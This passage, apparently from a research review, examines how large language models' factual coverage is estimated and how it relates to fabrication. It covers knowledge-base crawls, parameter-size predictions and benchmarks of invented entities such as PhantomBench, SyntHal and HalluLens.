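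Verification can remove many of these inventions. Hu and colleagues took 1,000 entities from the first GPTKB, searched the web for each, and had another model judge whether the results confirmed that it existed. They confirmed 74%, judged 9% plausible and found no support for 17%, which would be about 490,000 of the full 2.9 million. Fictional characters were a common problem. For example, GPT-4o mini produced series such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72". The confirmed share fell with distance from the crawl's starting point, to about 70% in the tenth layer.

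For GPT-4.1, Hu and colleagues confirmed 85% of entities and found no support for 11%. Applying the 85% to the earlier figure of 4.2 million, which allows for duplicates, gives about 3.6 million real entities. This estimate is rough because a real but obscure entity may have no useful search results, and an invented name may pass because it resembles a real one.

Checking that an entity exists also doesn't show that the model knows about it. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 statements from GPTKB v1.5 that they could not confirm. In 32 of them the object was wrong, as when the database lists William McKinley, the former US president, as the current representative of an Ohio congressional district. Only nine had a subject that was nonexistent, ambiguous or very obscure. An existence check would therefore count many entities as known even though the statements about them are false. Even true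 statements may be lucky guesses, and the crawl has no built-in correction for them.

Measured accuracy also depends on how the facts are checked. In *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a model with web search judged 93% of sampled facts to be true, compared with 75% for v1.5. But the judge could see GPT-5.1's description of the subject. Without these descriptions, the share fell to 80%. A description can help the judge identify the right entity, but it may also bias the judge towards GPT-5.1's version of the facts. Part of the apparent improvement over v1.5 may therefore come from the change in checking.

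Estimating coverage requires a population to compare the crawl's entity count with, even if every entity has been verified. An outside list such as Wikidata can provide one. If 43% of the 6.1 million entities in v1.5 are in Wikidata, the crawl found about 2.6 million of Wikidata's entries, or roughly 2%, before accounting for duplicates. The crawl did not query the model about most of the remaining 98%, so their absence doesn't show that the model doesn't know them.

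These problems can distort tests of whether coverage affects hallucination. A model that readily invents facts will have a large unverified crawl and a high fabrication rate. Comparing raw crawl sizes could therefore make coverage appear to increase hallucination even if it had no effect. KnowSum discards invented names, but its totals depend on how varied a model's answers are, and training that makes a model more cautious might also make its answers more uniform. A safer use of crawls is to collect candidate entities from several models, verify them, and ask every model the same questions about a random sample.

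## Predicting coverage from model size and topic frequency

Sampling and crawling both require asking the model many questions. Some researchers instead try to predict whether a model knows a fact, using the model's parameter count and how often its training text mentions the fact. Researchers can also use the link between size and knowledge to estimate a closed model's size from what it knows.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

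Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied early open models whose training text is public. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Software took about three weeks on a 128-core machine to label the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text.

A document can mention both Dante and Florence without stating where Dante was born. When the researchers checked one document for each of 300 trivia questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting the documents that mention both entities therefore overestimates how many contain the answer, but the counts still predicted accuracy. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions when ten documents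 mentioned both entities and over 55% when 10,000 did.

The number of documents that mention one entity predicts accuracy less well than the number that mention both. Among questions for which fewer than five documents mentioned both entities, accuracy was unrelated to how many documents mentioned either one alone. A model can therefore answer many questions about a famous person correctly and still get one wrong because the fact appears in few documents.

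People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the rarest facts, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. To test whether the number of relevant documents affects accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, chose 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both entities in any of those questions, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on those with few, because the original model rarely got them right either. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, so the second model also had less training, but that alone wouldn't explain why the drop in accuracy depended on the number of deleted documents.

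These results suggest that a researcher could, in principle, estimate coverage by measuring how accuracy rises with the document count, counting the documents for every fact in a population, and adding up the predicted chances of a correct answer. If the training text is private, counts from public text could partly substitute for it, because document counts from five public text collections had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with each other. Rare facts are a bigger problem, because most of the trivia questions concerned facts that appear in 100 to 100,000 documents, and the researchers discarded questions with no matching documents. Their curve therefore provides little information about the millions of facts that appear once or twice.

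Accuracy on rare facts also rose with model size. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and calculated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, more than five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model. That forecast came from a single family of models and now looks too pessimistic. GPT-5 surely has far fewer parameters, yet it recalled about 72% of facts from little-read Wikipedia pages in the test by Calderon and colleagues, although the questions were different.

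### A formula that combines size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and topic frequency in one formula. In each of 38 model runs, they asked for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They measured a topic's frequency by the number of works about it in OpenAlex, which ranged from about 1.2 million for climate change to 32 for school dropout prevention in rural areas. A verification service compared each reference's title, authors, year and other details with published records. The researchers multiplied the resulting accuracy score by a relevance score to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

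The prompt required ten references and no commentary, so a model that knew only three had to invent seven or break the instructions. Models produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested and refused a topic outright in only one run. The experiment therefore measures recall when models have little room to abstain, and it can't show whether models that know more are also more likely to guess.

The researchers fitted their formula to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word they produce. The result was

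quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula predicts a quality of 0.11 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.35 for one with 70 billion. For a topic with a million works, the larger model's predicted quality is 0.57. A tenfold increase in topic frequency has about the same effect as doubling the model's size.

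The formula assumes that a model recalls a fact if that fact's signal exceeds the noise from other stored facts. The noise arises because a model stores more facts than it has independent directions, so the stored patterns overlap and retrieving one fact also picks up traces of others. If the patterns point in roughly random directions in a space with N dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√N, so quadrupling N halves the noise. Larger models have more dimensions and therefore less noise, while facts that appear more often in training have stronger signals.

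Suppose that signal strength grows as a power of S and the noise shrinks as a power of P. The signal-to-noise ratio is then proportional to PᵃSᵇ for some positive a and b, and its logarithm is

a log P + b log S + a constant.

This has the same form as the sum inside the sigmoid. Smith and colleagues chose a sigmoid because quality has to stay between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that other explanations could also fit their data.

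The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality across models and topics (R² = 0.60), and size alone accounts for 42%. Within individual model families, R² ranges from 0.74 to 0.94, but two of the four families had only three models each. Other factors also matter, because models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23.

The references that models got right also support the idea that larger models know more obscure works. The median correct reference from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. The service could verify only 22 of the 215 references from the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Eight of that model's nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

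Smith co-founded the verification service, which is a conflict of interest, so the other four researchers compared its results with human ratings. The results matched 94% of 301 ratings, and the only errors were failures to confirm real papers.

A more serious difficulty is that S measures two things at once. A topic with more publications probably appears more often in the training text, but it also has more real papers that a model could cite. Part of the apparent effect of frequency may therefore come from the larger number of acceptable answers. The references were also selected by the model, so the score reflects the papers it recalls best, not how large a share of all papers it can recall.

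Extrapolation is risky here as well. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. The researchers calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, while the rounded values in the formula above give about 33 trillion. Both figures far exceed the 405 billion parameters of the largest dense model in the fit.

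### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter under favourable conditions. If that is the limit, a model that knows a great many unrelated facts must be large. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026, Bojie Li of Pine AI used this idea to estimate how many parameters closed models have.

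The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Wikidata supplied 557 questions, and another 345 ask for a computer scientist's research area and one paper, system, institution or colleague connected with their work. A language model wrote most of the easier questions. Li used six "landmark" models of increasing ability to sort the questions, placing each one in the tier of the weakest landmark that answered it correctly:

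| Tier | Landmark model | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | When was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion parameters | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
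| 7 | none | What does the Bolshaya Khopa river flow into? |

Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker landmark model got them right and a stronger one got them wrong, which often means a question is ambiguous. The landmarks' own scores are inflated because their answers were used to sort the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 94% on tier 6 largely because the tier consists of questions it got right, so its score can't be used to estimate its size.

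A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. Li plotted the scores of 89 open models against the logarithm of their known sizes and fitted a straight line, which can also be used to estimate a model's size from its score. In the first version of the paper, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from about 3 trillion to 29 trillion.

Using the line to estimate a model's size from its score magnifies small errors in the score. In the first version, a tenfold increase in size added about 14.7 percentage points to the score, so one extra point raises the estimated size by about 17%, and ten extra points raise it almost fivefold.

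### How the scoring rule changed the answer

Two outside researchers reran the analysis and found two problems. The first version deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model could score below zero on a hard tier. According to the text, these negative scores counted in full, but the code replaced them with zero.

Suppose a small model answers 5% of the questions in a hard tier correctly and 85% incorrectly, and refuses the rest. Its score should be −80%, but the code recorded 0%. Replacing negative scores with zero removed the penalty for many of the small models' wrong answers and raised their overall scores, but had little effect on the strongest models. This flattened the fitted line, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model.

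The outside researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or as having a wrong answer in the key. Many asked about a computer scientist who shares a name with another researcher. After they removed these questions and counted negative scores in full, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.3 trillion to 8.3 trillion. Most of the drop came from the scoring change, which alone reduced one version of the estimate from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion. They presented the 1.5 trillion figure as a sign of how sensitive the method is, not as the model's true size.

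Li accepted the criticisms and explained that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review. Li then recalculated the GPT-5.5 estimate with different penalties, treatments of negative scores and sets of open models. The results ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

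In the revised paper, from July 2026, Li removed the penalty for wrong answers, so scores can no longer be negative. Li also dropped 89 ambiguous or faulty questions and fitted the line to 93 open models:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so log₁₀ N is (0.826 − 0.242)/0.159, or about 3.67, and N is about 4,700 billion. The revised paper gives this as a band from 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion parameters.

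To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The predictions were within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. That accuracy is good enough to distinguish a model with 10 billion parameters from one with a trillion. The check is weaker evidence for the largest closed models, because very few open models have more than a trillion parameters.

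The choice of penalty still affects how models compare. The revised paper includes estimates under several penalties, with negative tier scores set to zero:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| 0.5 | 1.5 trillion | 0.9 trillion |
| 1 | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| 2 | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

When the same answers are scored under two different rules, GPT-4.1 appears to be four times as large as Opus 4.7 under one and slightly smaller under the other. GPT-4.1 usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer, while Opus 4.7 often refuses. As with raw crawl sizes, a score meant to measure coverage therefore partly measures the tendency to guess.

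The line can also predict a model's score from its known size, and gives about 72% for a trillion parameters. The score is an average over seven tiers that Li defined by what particular models could answer, so it doesn't measure the share of all entities that a model knows. It can help rank models by coverage, but it can't replace a random sample for estimating how many entities they know.

### Refusals, guesses and reasoning

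Without a penalty, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses can know more than its score shows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and refused 15% of tier 5 questions. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1% and refused 85% of them. The revised formula gives about 1.1 trillion parameters for the older model and 49 billion for the newer one. A 22-fold reduction in size is hard to believe, and Li attributes most of the gap to refusals. But nobody has shown that Sonnet 4 could have answered the questions it refused, so its score is best read as a lower limit on its knowledge.

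Guessing, by contrast, raises a model's score. SmolLM2 360M, a tiny model, scored 18% on tier 7, almost as high as GPT-5.5's 20%, while a SmolLM2 model nearly five times as large scored 3%. The tiny model can hardly know that many facts that all six landmark models missed. Half the questions in the tier are about computer scientists, and a model gets half a mark for naming the right research area without any supporting detail. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the tiny model's score.

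Letting a model reason before it answers can also change the estimate. Across 30 pairs of model versions, reasoning raised the score by 2.3 percentage points on average, but the changes ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most. Its estimated size rose from 181 billion parameters to 2.2 trillion, compared with an actual size of 1.6 trillion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost the most, probably because it refused more questions when it reasoned. Reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact but can also make it more cautious, and a single score does not separate the two effects.

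### Ambiguous names and uneven facts

The revised paper's check of ambiguous questions changed the size estimates for leading models by less than 5%. Mistakes in the answer key matter more for individual questions, because they can make an easy fact look obscure. When Li corrected some wrong answers taken from Wikidata, the questions moved from tier 7 to tier 5, because models that had seemed wrong were right.

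Common names seem to make people harder for models to recognise. At similar citation counts, models recognised 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian surnames or only an initial for a given name, compared with 44.6% of those with distinctive names. Other differences between the groups may contribute to this gap.

Fame helps a model with some facts more than others. Li compared questions about the names of institutions, bridges and other entities with questions about the years they were founded or opened. For entities with articles in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models got 73% of names right but only 47% of years. For entities with articles in five or fewer, they got 30% of names and 26% of years right. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that documents must mention the subject and the answer together to help a model learn the answer. Thousands of pages may mention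 a famous bridge without giving the year it opened.

Models also tend to guess when asked for a year. They answered 37–47% of questions about years incorrectly, compared with under 1% of questions about capitals. Two tests of equally obscure entities could therefore produce very different hallucination rates if one consists mostly of questions about dates.

### What survived the reanalysis

The main trends in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* are better supported than its size estimates. Models with more parameters know more rare facts. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each word, and their total parameters seem to matter more than these active ones. Among 41 such open models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the models vary much less in active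 parameters than in total parameters. But in Smith and colleagues' work, mixture-of-experts models also fitted the general trend when measured by total parameters.

Newer models did not have detectably more factual knowledge than older models of the same size. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and estimated that, after adjusting for size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.04 points a month to a rise of 0.33, which is consistent with no improvement or with a gain of up to about 4 points a year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that relies more on reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month.

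More frequent refusals in newer models could hide an improvement under the revised scoring, which gives a refusal no more credit than a wrong answer. But the outside researchers used the earlier scoring, which penalised only wrong answers, and also found no clear improvement after trying several versions of the analysis, including some that allowed for differences between developers. Better training has made models of a given size much better at reasoning, but it does not seem to have let them store many more obscure facts.

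### Wrong answers from small and large models

The outside researchers observed that smaller models refused less often and gave more wrong answers. The published results support this if refusals are counted as a share of the questions a model did not get right. On tier 5, the 16 open models with up to 4 billion parameters answered an average of 64% of the questions wrongly, compared with 17% for the 32 open model versions with over 200 billion. Much of this gap arises because the larger models knew more of the answers. Among the questions they did not get right, the small models answered about 68% wrongly and the large ones about 40%. These last two percentages are approximate because some answers received half marks.

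The lower conditional rate for large models is not good evidence that knowing more facts makes a model more cautious, because large and small models lack different facts and because developers train their models differently. Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B are about the same size, and both got almost nothing right on tier 5, but Gemma gave wrong answers to 97% of the questions and Llama to only 6%.

The trend can reverse within one model family. GPT-5 nano got 5% of tier 5 questions right and 6% wrong, while the full GPT-5 got 80% right and 5% wrong. Their overall error rates are almost equal, but among the questions each model didn't get right, nano gave a wrong answer to about 6% and GPT-5 to 25%. GPT-5 may be more likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer, or the few questions it missed may be ones with plausible wrong answers.

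## Tests with entities that do not exist

A set of invented entities is unknown to every model, because there are no facts to learn about, for example, a festival that never took place. This gives all models the same test, whereas the questions about real entities that GPT-5 misses differ from those that GPT-5 nano misses.

Accuracy on questions about invented entities is zero, so the overall error rate and the conditional hallucination rate both equal the fabrication rate. Grading needs no answer key, because any specific fact a model gives about such an entity is made up.

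*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody can establish whether a model's training text mentioned an obscure real entity, so such entities would be a poor substitute for invented ones. Researchers can also invent new names to replace published ones, which later models may train on.

### How PhantomBench builds its names

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a test with 62,411 invented names. About 36,900 are technical terms from medicine, science and law, and the other 25,500 are mostly names of events, with some creative works and places. Jung and Gonen left out names of people for privacy reasons.

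The invented entity names combine common patterns from real names, such as "Battle for", with rarer words, such as "Wagner". Examples include "Battle for Wagner", "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" and "Delta Air train crash". The invented technical terms are real terms with half their words replaced by words from other terms or by blends. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", where "entermolecule" combines parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule".

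They then searched for each name in Dolma, a public text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and discarded any name that appeared there. This check can miss real things that people usually call by a slightly different name, or that first appeared after the collection ends in 2023.

Each model answered questions about whether a named thing exists, what it is, when it happened or appeared, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply was an abstention, counting replies that expressed doubt, asked for context or described a similar real thing instead. On 120 replies, it agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

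A reply that counts as an abstention can still contain false statements. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 (17%) included false information about something related.

### Large differences between models of similar size

Six open models answered questions about all the names. Their average fabrication rates were:

| Model | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.3% |
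| Mistral 7B | 33.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% |

Coverage is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B recognised the same share of real entities in the tests by Robertson and colleagues, yet Gemma's fabrication rate here is more than twice Llama's.

### How the wording changes the rate

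The six models fabricated least when the question left open whether the thing existed. On average, they wrongly accepted 16% of the names when asked whether the thing existed, but made up an answer 33% of the time when asked what it was. The gap was much larger for GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. At its low reasoning setting, it accepted 5% of invented entities when asked whether they existed, but fabricated 80% of its answers when asked where they were.

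Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to make things up when a question assumes that the thing exists. This probably explains much of the gap, but Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, since it accepted 10% of names when asked whether they existed and invented a date for only 1%. Because the correct answer to the existence question is always no, a model that denied the existence of everything would get a perfect score, just as a model that agreed with everything did in the yes-or-no check by Oh and colleagues.

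*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found a similar effect with false claims instead of invented names. When the question strongly presupposed the claim, models with reasoning enabled still failed to challenge it 37–70% of the time. The researchers also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim, and in 57% of them the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning.

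General instructions affect the hallucination rate even more than the question does. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) created SyntHal, a test with 15 relations and 200 invented subjects for each. Its questions include who runs Dalete Systems and what country Tedoso Hall is in. The researchers ran it with three system prompts, which are instructions that a model receives before the user's question. One was an instruction to answer in a single short phrase, one was empty, and one was an instruction to answer only if the model knew the answer and otherwise to reply "I don't know".

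| Model | Short phrase | No instruction | Answer only if you know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Depending on the prompt, Qwen's fabrication rate can be 87%, 27% or 0% with no change in what the model knows. The models' ranking also changes, since Qwen fabricates more than Gemma under the first prompt but less when there is no instruction. The last column does not prove that the problem is easy to solve, because Lu and colleagues did not test how many real questions the same instruction would make the models refuse.

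### Some facts are easier to invent

With the short-phrase prompt, models fabricated answers far more often for some relations than for others. Lu and colleagues try to explain this difference with relational linearity, a measure of how simply a model's internal representations connect subjects to answers.

A model represents each name as a long list of numbers. For each relation, Lu and colleagues took the representations of real subjects, s, and of their correct answers, o, and fitted a single rule to convert one into the other:

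ô = Ws + b.

Here ô is the predicted answer, W is a table of weights and b is a fixed shift. They fitted the rule to three quarters of the real pairs and tested it on the rest. The linearity score is the average of

cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o),

where the cosine is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and lower if they don't. A high score means that the rule brings the subject much closer to the correct answer. In the examples that Lu and colleagues give, the score is 0.94 for the country a landmark is in, 0.92 for a star's constellation and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

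A model can apply a rule like this to any name, even an invented one, and arrive at a constellation. One model answered "Scorpius" for the invented star Bolo-03459. No similar rule links a company to its chief executive, so a model that doesn't have the fact has less basis for a guess and may abstain more readily.

Across the 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the fabrication rate was 0.58 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen, 0.66 for Gemma and 0.84 for Mistral. With only 15 points per model, these figures are imprecise. For Gemma, the 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.95.

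A simpler explanation is that it's easier to guess when there are few possible answers. There are only 88 constellations and about 200 countries, but a chief executive could have almost any name. Lu and colleagues checked this by adding measures of how varied the real answers are. Linearity still helped predict fabrication with five of the six combinations they tried. With the sixth, the effective number of different answers, linearity raised the explained variation only from 61% to 65%, and the remaining effect could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that linearity causes fabrication.

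In PhantomBench, models fabricated more about technical terms when asked about meaning, uses or origins than when asked for a date or place, so a small number of possible answers is not the only thing that makes fabrication easy. Jung and Gonen suggest that the first kind of question allows a wider range of plausible answers. Many of the invented terms also have a meaning that can be guessed from their words. For example, a reader who knows that levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is a skin inflammation can work out what the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" would mean. A model that states this meaning without a caveat has arguably interpreted the phrase correctly, so the rates for events and other named things are better evidence about entities.

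### Larger models and models with specialist training

Larger models generally know more entities, so comparing sizes within a model family gives a rough test of the effect of coverage. These are the average PhantomBench rates over the four kinds of question, calculated from the published results for a subset of about 2,300 names:

| Model | Invented terms | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15% | 27% |
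| Qwen 3 4B | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 21% |

In the Qwen family, the fabrication rate for nonexistent entities fell steadily up to 14 billion parameters, then rose back to its starting level in larger models. In the Llama family, the larger model fabricated about four times as often as the smaller one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's leading models in 2025, fabricated 32% of the time about the same entities. That is six times the rate of Llama 3 8B, although Gemini must know far more real entities.

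SyntHal includes a similar comparison, in which Mistral Small 3 (24 billion parameters) refused 36% of the questions and Mistral Large (123 billion) refused 32%. They therefore fabricated answers to 64% and 68%, although the larger model almost certainly knows more. The models are separate releases, and differences in their training could hide an effect of coverage. But if that effect were large, those differences would have to cancel almost all of it to produce rates this close.

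A second pair of models in SyntHal shows that post-training can greatly reduce fabrication. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 34% of the questions and fabricated answers to about 66%. The Instruct version, which developers trained further to follow instructions, refused 80% and fabricated answers to about 20%. Both versions have the same number of parameters and learned most of their facts in the same pretraining, so a difference in how many entities they know is unlikely to explain the drop. The real effect may be even larger, because the judge also counted off-topic replies as refusals, and base models are more likely to give those.

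Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Gemma 3 12B also had instruction training, but it fabricated more than any of the other five models that answered all of PhantomBench.

Further training on a specialist field comes closer to adding knowledge while keeping a model's size fixed. Jung and Gonen tested three specialist models on invented terms from their own fields. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, fabricated 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. The other two models were based on Mistral 7B and fabricated more often than it did. The rate rose from 67% to 76% for BioMistral, a biomedical model, and from 64% to 90% for SaulLM, a legal model. If knowledge alone had a strong effect, we might expect all three rates to move in the same direction. But specialist training also changes how a model responds to questions, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect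 of knowledge.

The evidence that reasoning models fabricate more is weaker. GPT-OSS 20B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had higher rates than most of the other models, and Jung and Gonen take this as a sign that reasoning models are more prone to fabricate. However, they did not compare either model with a version that lacks reasoning training. Raising GPT-OSS's reasoning effort from low to medium reduced its average rate for entities from 51% to 42%. That drop is hard to interpret because about half of its replies to questions about dates and places were cut off at the length limit, and Jung and Gonen excluded those replies.

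### Caution about real entities

A model can get a low fabrication rate by refusing nearly everything, so Jung and Gonen also asked about well-known things, defined as those that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Most models abstained much more often on invented names than on well-known ones. But the models that abstained most on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their low fabrication rate comes from general caution.

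HalluLens, a test by Bang and colleagues, shows this more clearly because the same 13 models answered questions about both real and invented things. The questions about real things came from Wikipedia, which the models had very likely seen in training. The researchers made one set of invented names by mixing words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, which produced names such as "Penapis lusitanica". For a second set, language models made up businesses, events and products, and the researchers used a search engine to check that the names were not already in use.

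| Model | Correct on real questions | Refused real questions | Fabricated about invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 83% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30% | 52% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 57% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 20% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 8% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 14% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 4% | 42% |

Across all 13 models, those that refused more real questions tended to have lower fabrication rates (a correlation of about −0.70), while accuracy on real questions had almost no correlation with the fabrication rate (about −0.06). Accuracy is an imperfect measure of coverage here because some of the models refuse so often. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, probably knows much more than its 32% accuracy suggests.

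Llama 3.3 70B answered more real questions correctly than Llama 3.1 70B, but it also fabricated more about invented names. A likely reason is that Llama 3.3 refuses much less often, which raises both its accuracy and its fabrication rate. Using accuracy as a measure of coverage could therefore mislead someone into concluding that learning more facts had made the model worse at recognising what it doesn't know.

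*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes an extreme case, a commercially deployed model that runs on users' devices. It refused only 0.7% of 150 questions that had answers, but made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about nonexistent things. Comparable small models from the Gemma and Llama families made up answers to false-premise questions about 26% and 13% of the time.

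Some refusals depend on the topic rather than on whether the model recognises a name. The Gemma 2 models tested in HalluLens declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so their fabrication rate for medicines was 0%. For invented bacteria, Gemma 2 27B had a rate of 90%.

Since the tests differ in so many ways, a single fabrication rate means little without the details. Three models took part in all three tests:

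| Model | PhantomBench | SyntHal, short-phrase prompt | HalluLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 20% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9% | 87% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 48% | 86% |

Llama had the lowest rate on each test, but Qwen was close to Llama on one and far worse than Mistral on another. The tests differ in how they mark answers as well as in their prompts, and both affect the rates. SyntHal counts a reply such as "I am not sure, but his name might be John" as a fabrication, while the PhantomBench judge could accept a sufficiently uncertain answer as an abstention.

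### Results for newer models

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models released between 2023 and 2025 on 200 invented names for microbes. The names were of four kinds, with 50 of each: pairs of English words such as "Amber Field", invented Latin names such as "Solispira lumina", real genus names with an invented second part, and invented genus names with a real second part.

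In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues asked models to rate their knowledge of nonexistent microbes rather than give facts about them. Each model could rate its knowledge as limited, moderate or extensive, or answer "NA" if the species was not real or the model had no information about it. Any rating other than "NA" counted as a hallucination. The rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, with GPT-5 at 2.5% and Grok 4 at 4%. Many of these errors were claims of limited knowledge. According to the project page, the weakest models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge about 65% of the time, and leading models did so at most 0.5% of the time.

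*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that GPT-5 knew far more obscure facts than GPT-5 nano, but both rarely claimed to know the invented microbes. GPT-5 made five false claims out of 200 and nano made one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prompt explicitly offered "NA" as an answer, and the gap might be larger for ordinary questions. GPT-5 nano was also unusually cautious about real species, answering "NA" for about twice as many of them as other models did.

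Münch and colleagues found that larger and newer models generally did better, although GPT-4o, a large model, still made a moderate number of false claims. Because newer models differ in both size and training, this trend does not show that knowing more reduces false claims.

BullshitBench, a related test, has 100 nonsensical questions from fields such as medicine, law and software. Most involve a flawed idea instead of an invented entity, but a model should challenge these too. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from all developers accepted such questions at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Late that year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to challenge more than 70% of them. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reports results for over 80 models and concludes that developers can train this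 ability and that it does not simply come from greater size or more reasoning. This fits the large gap between the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, though outsiders cannot tell which part of Anthropic's training made the difference.

### Whether invented names look stranger than real ones

Invented names may look odder than the names of obscure real things. Some PhantomBench names are clearly odd, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital". If models abstain because a name looks wrong, they will fabricate less often in these tests than they would when asked about real but unfamiliar entities.

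Jung and Gonen had two people rate invented and rare real names on a five-point scale. The ratings showed no clear difference for technical terms. For entities, invented names scored 3.71 for plausibility, compared with 4.29 for real ones, and 2.64 for how specific they seemed, compared with 3.62. Only the difference in specificity was statistically significant, but the test covered 60 invented entities and 12 rare real ones, so it could easily have missed a true difference in plausibility.

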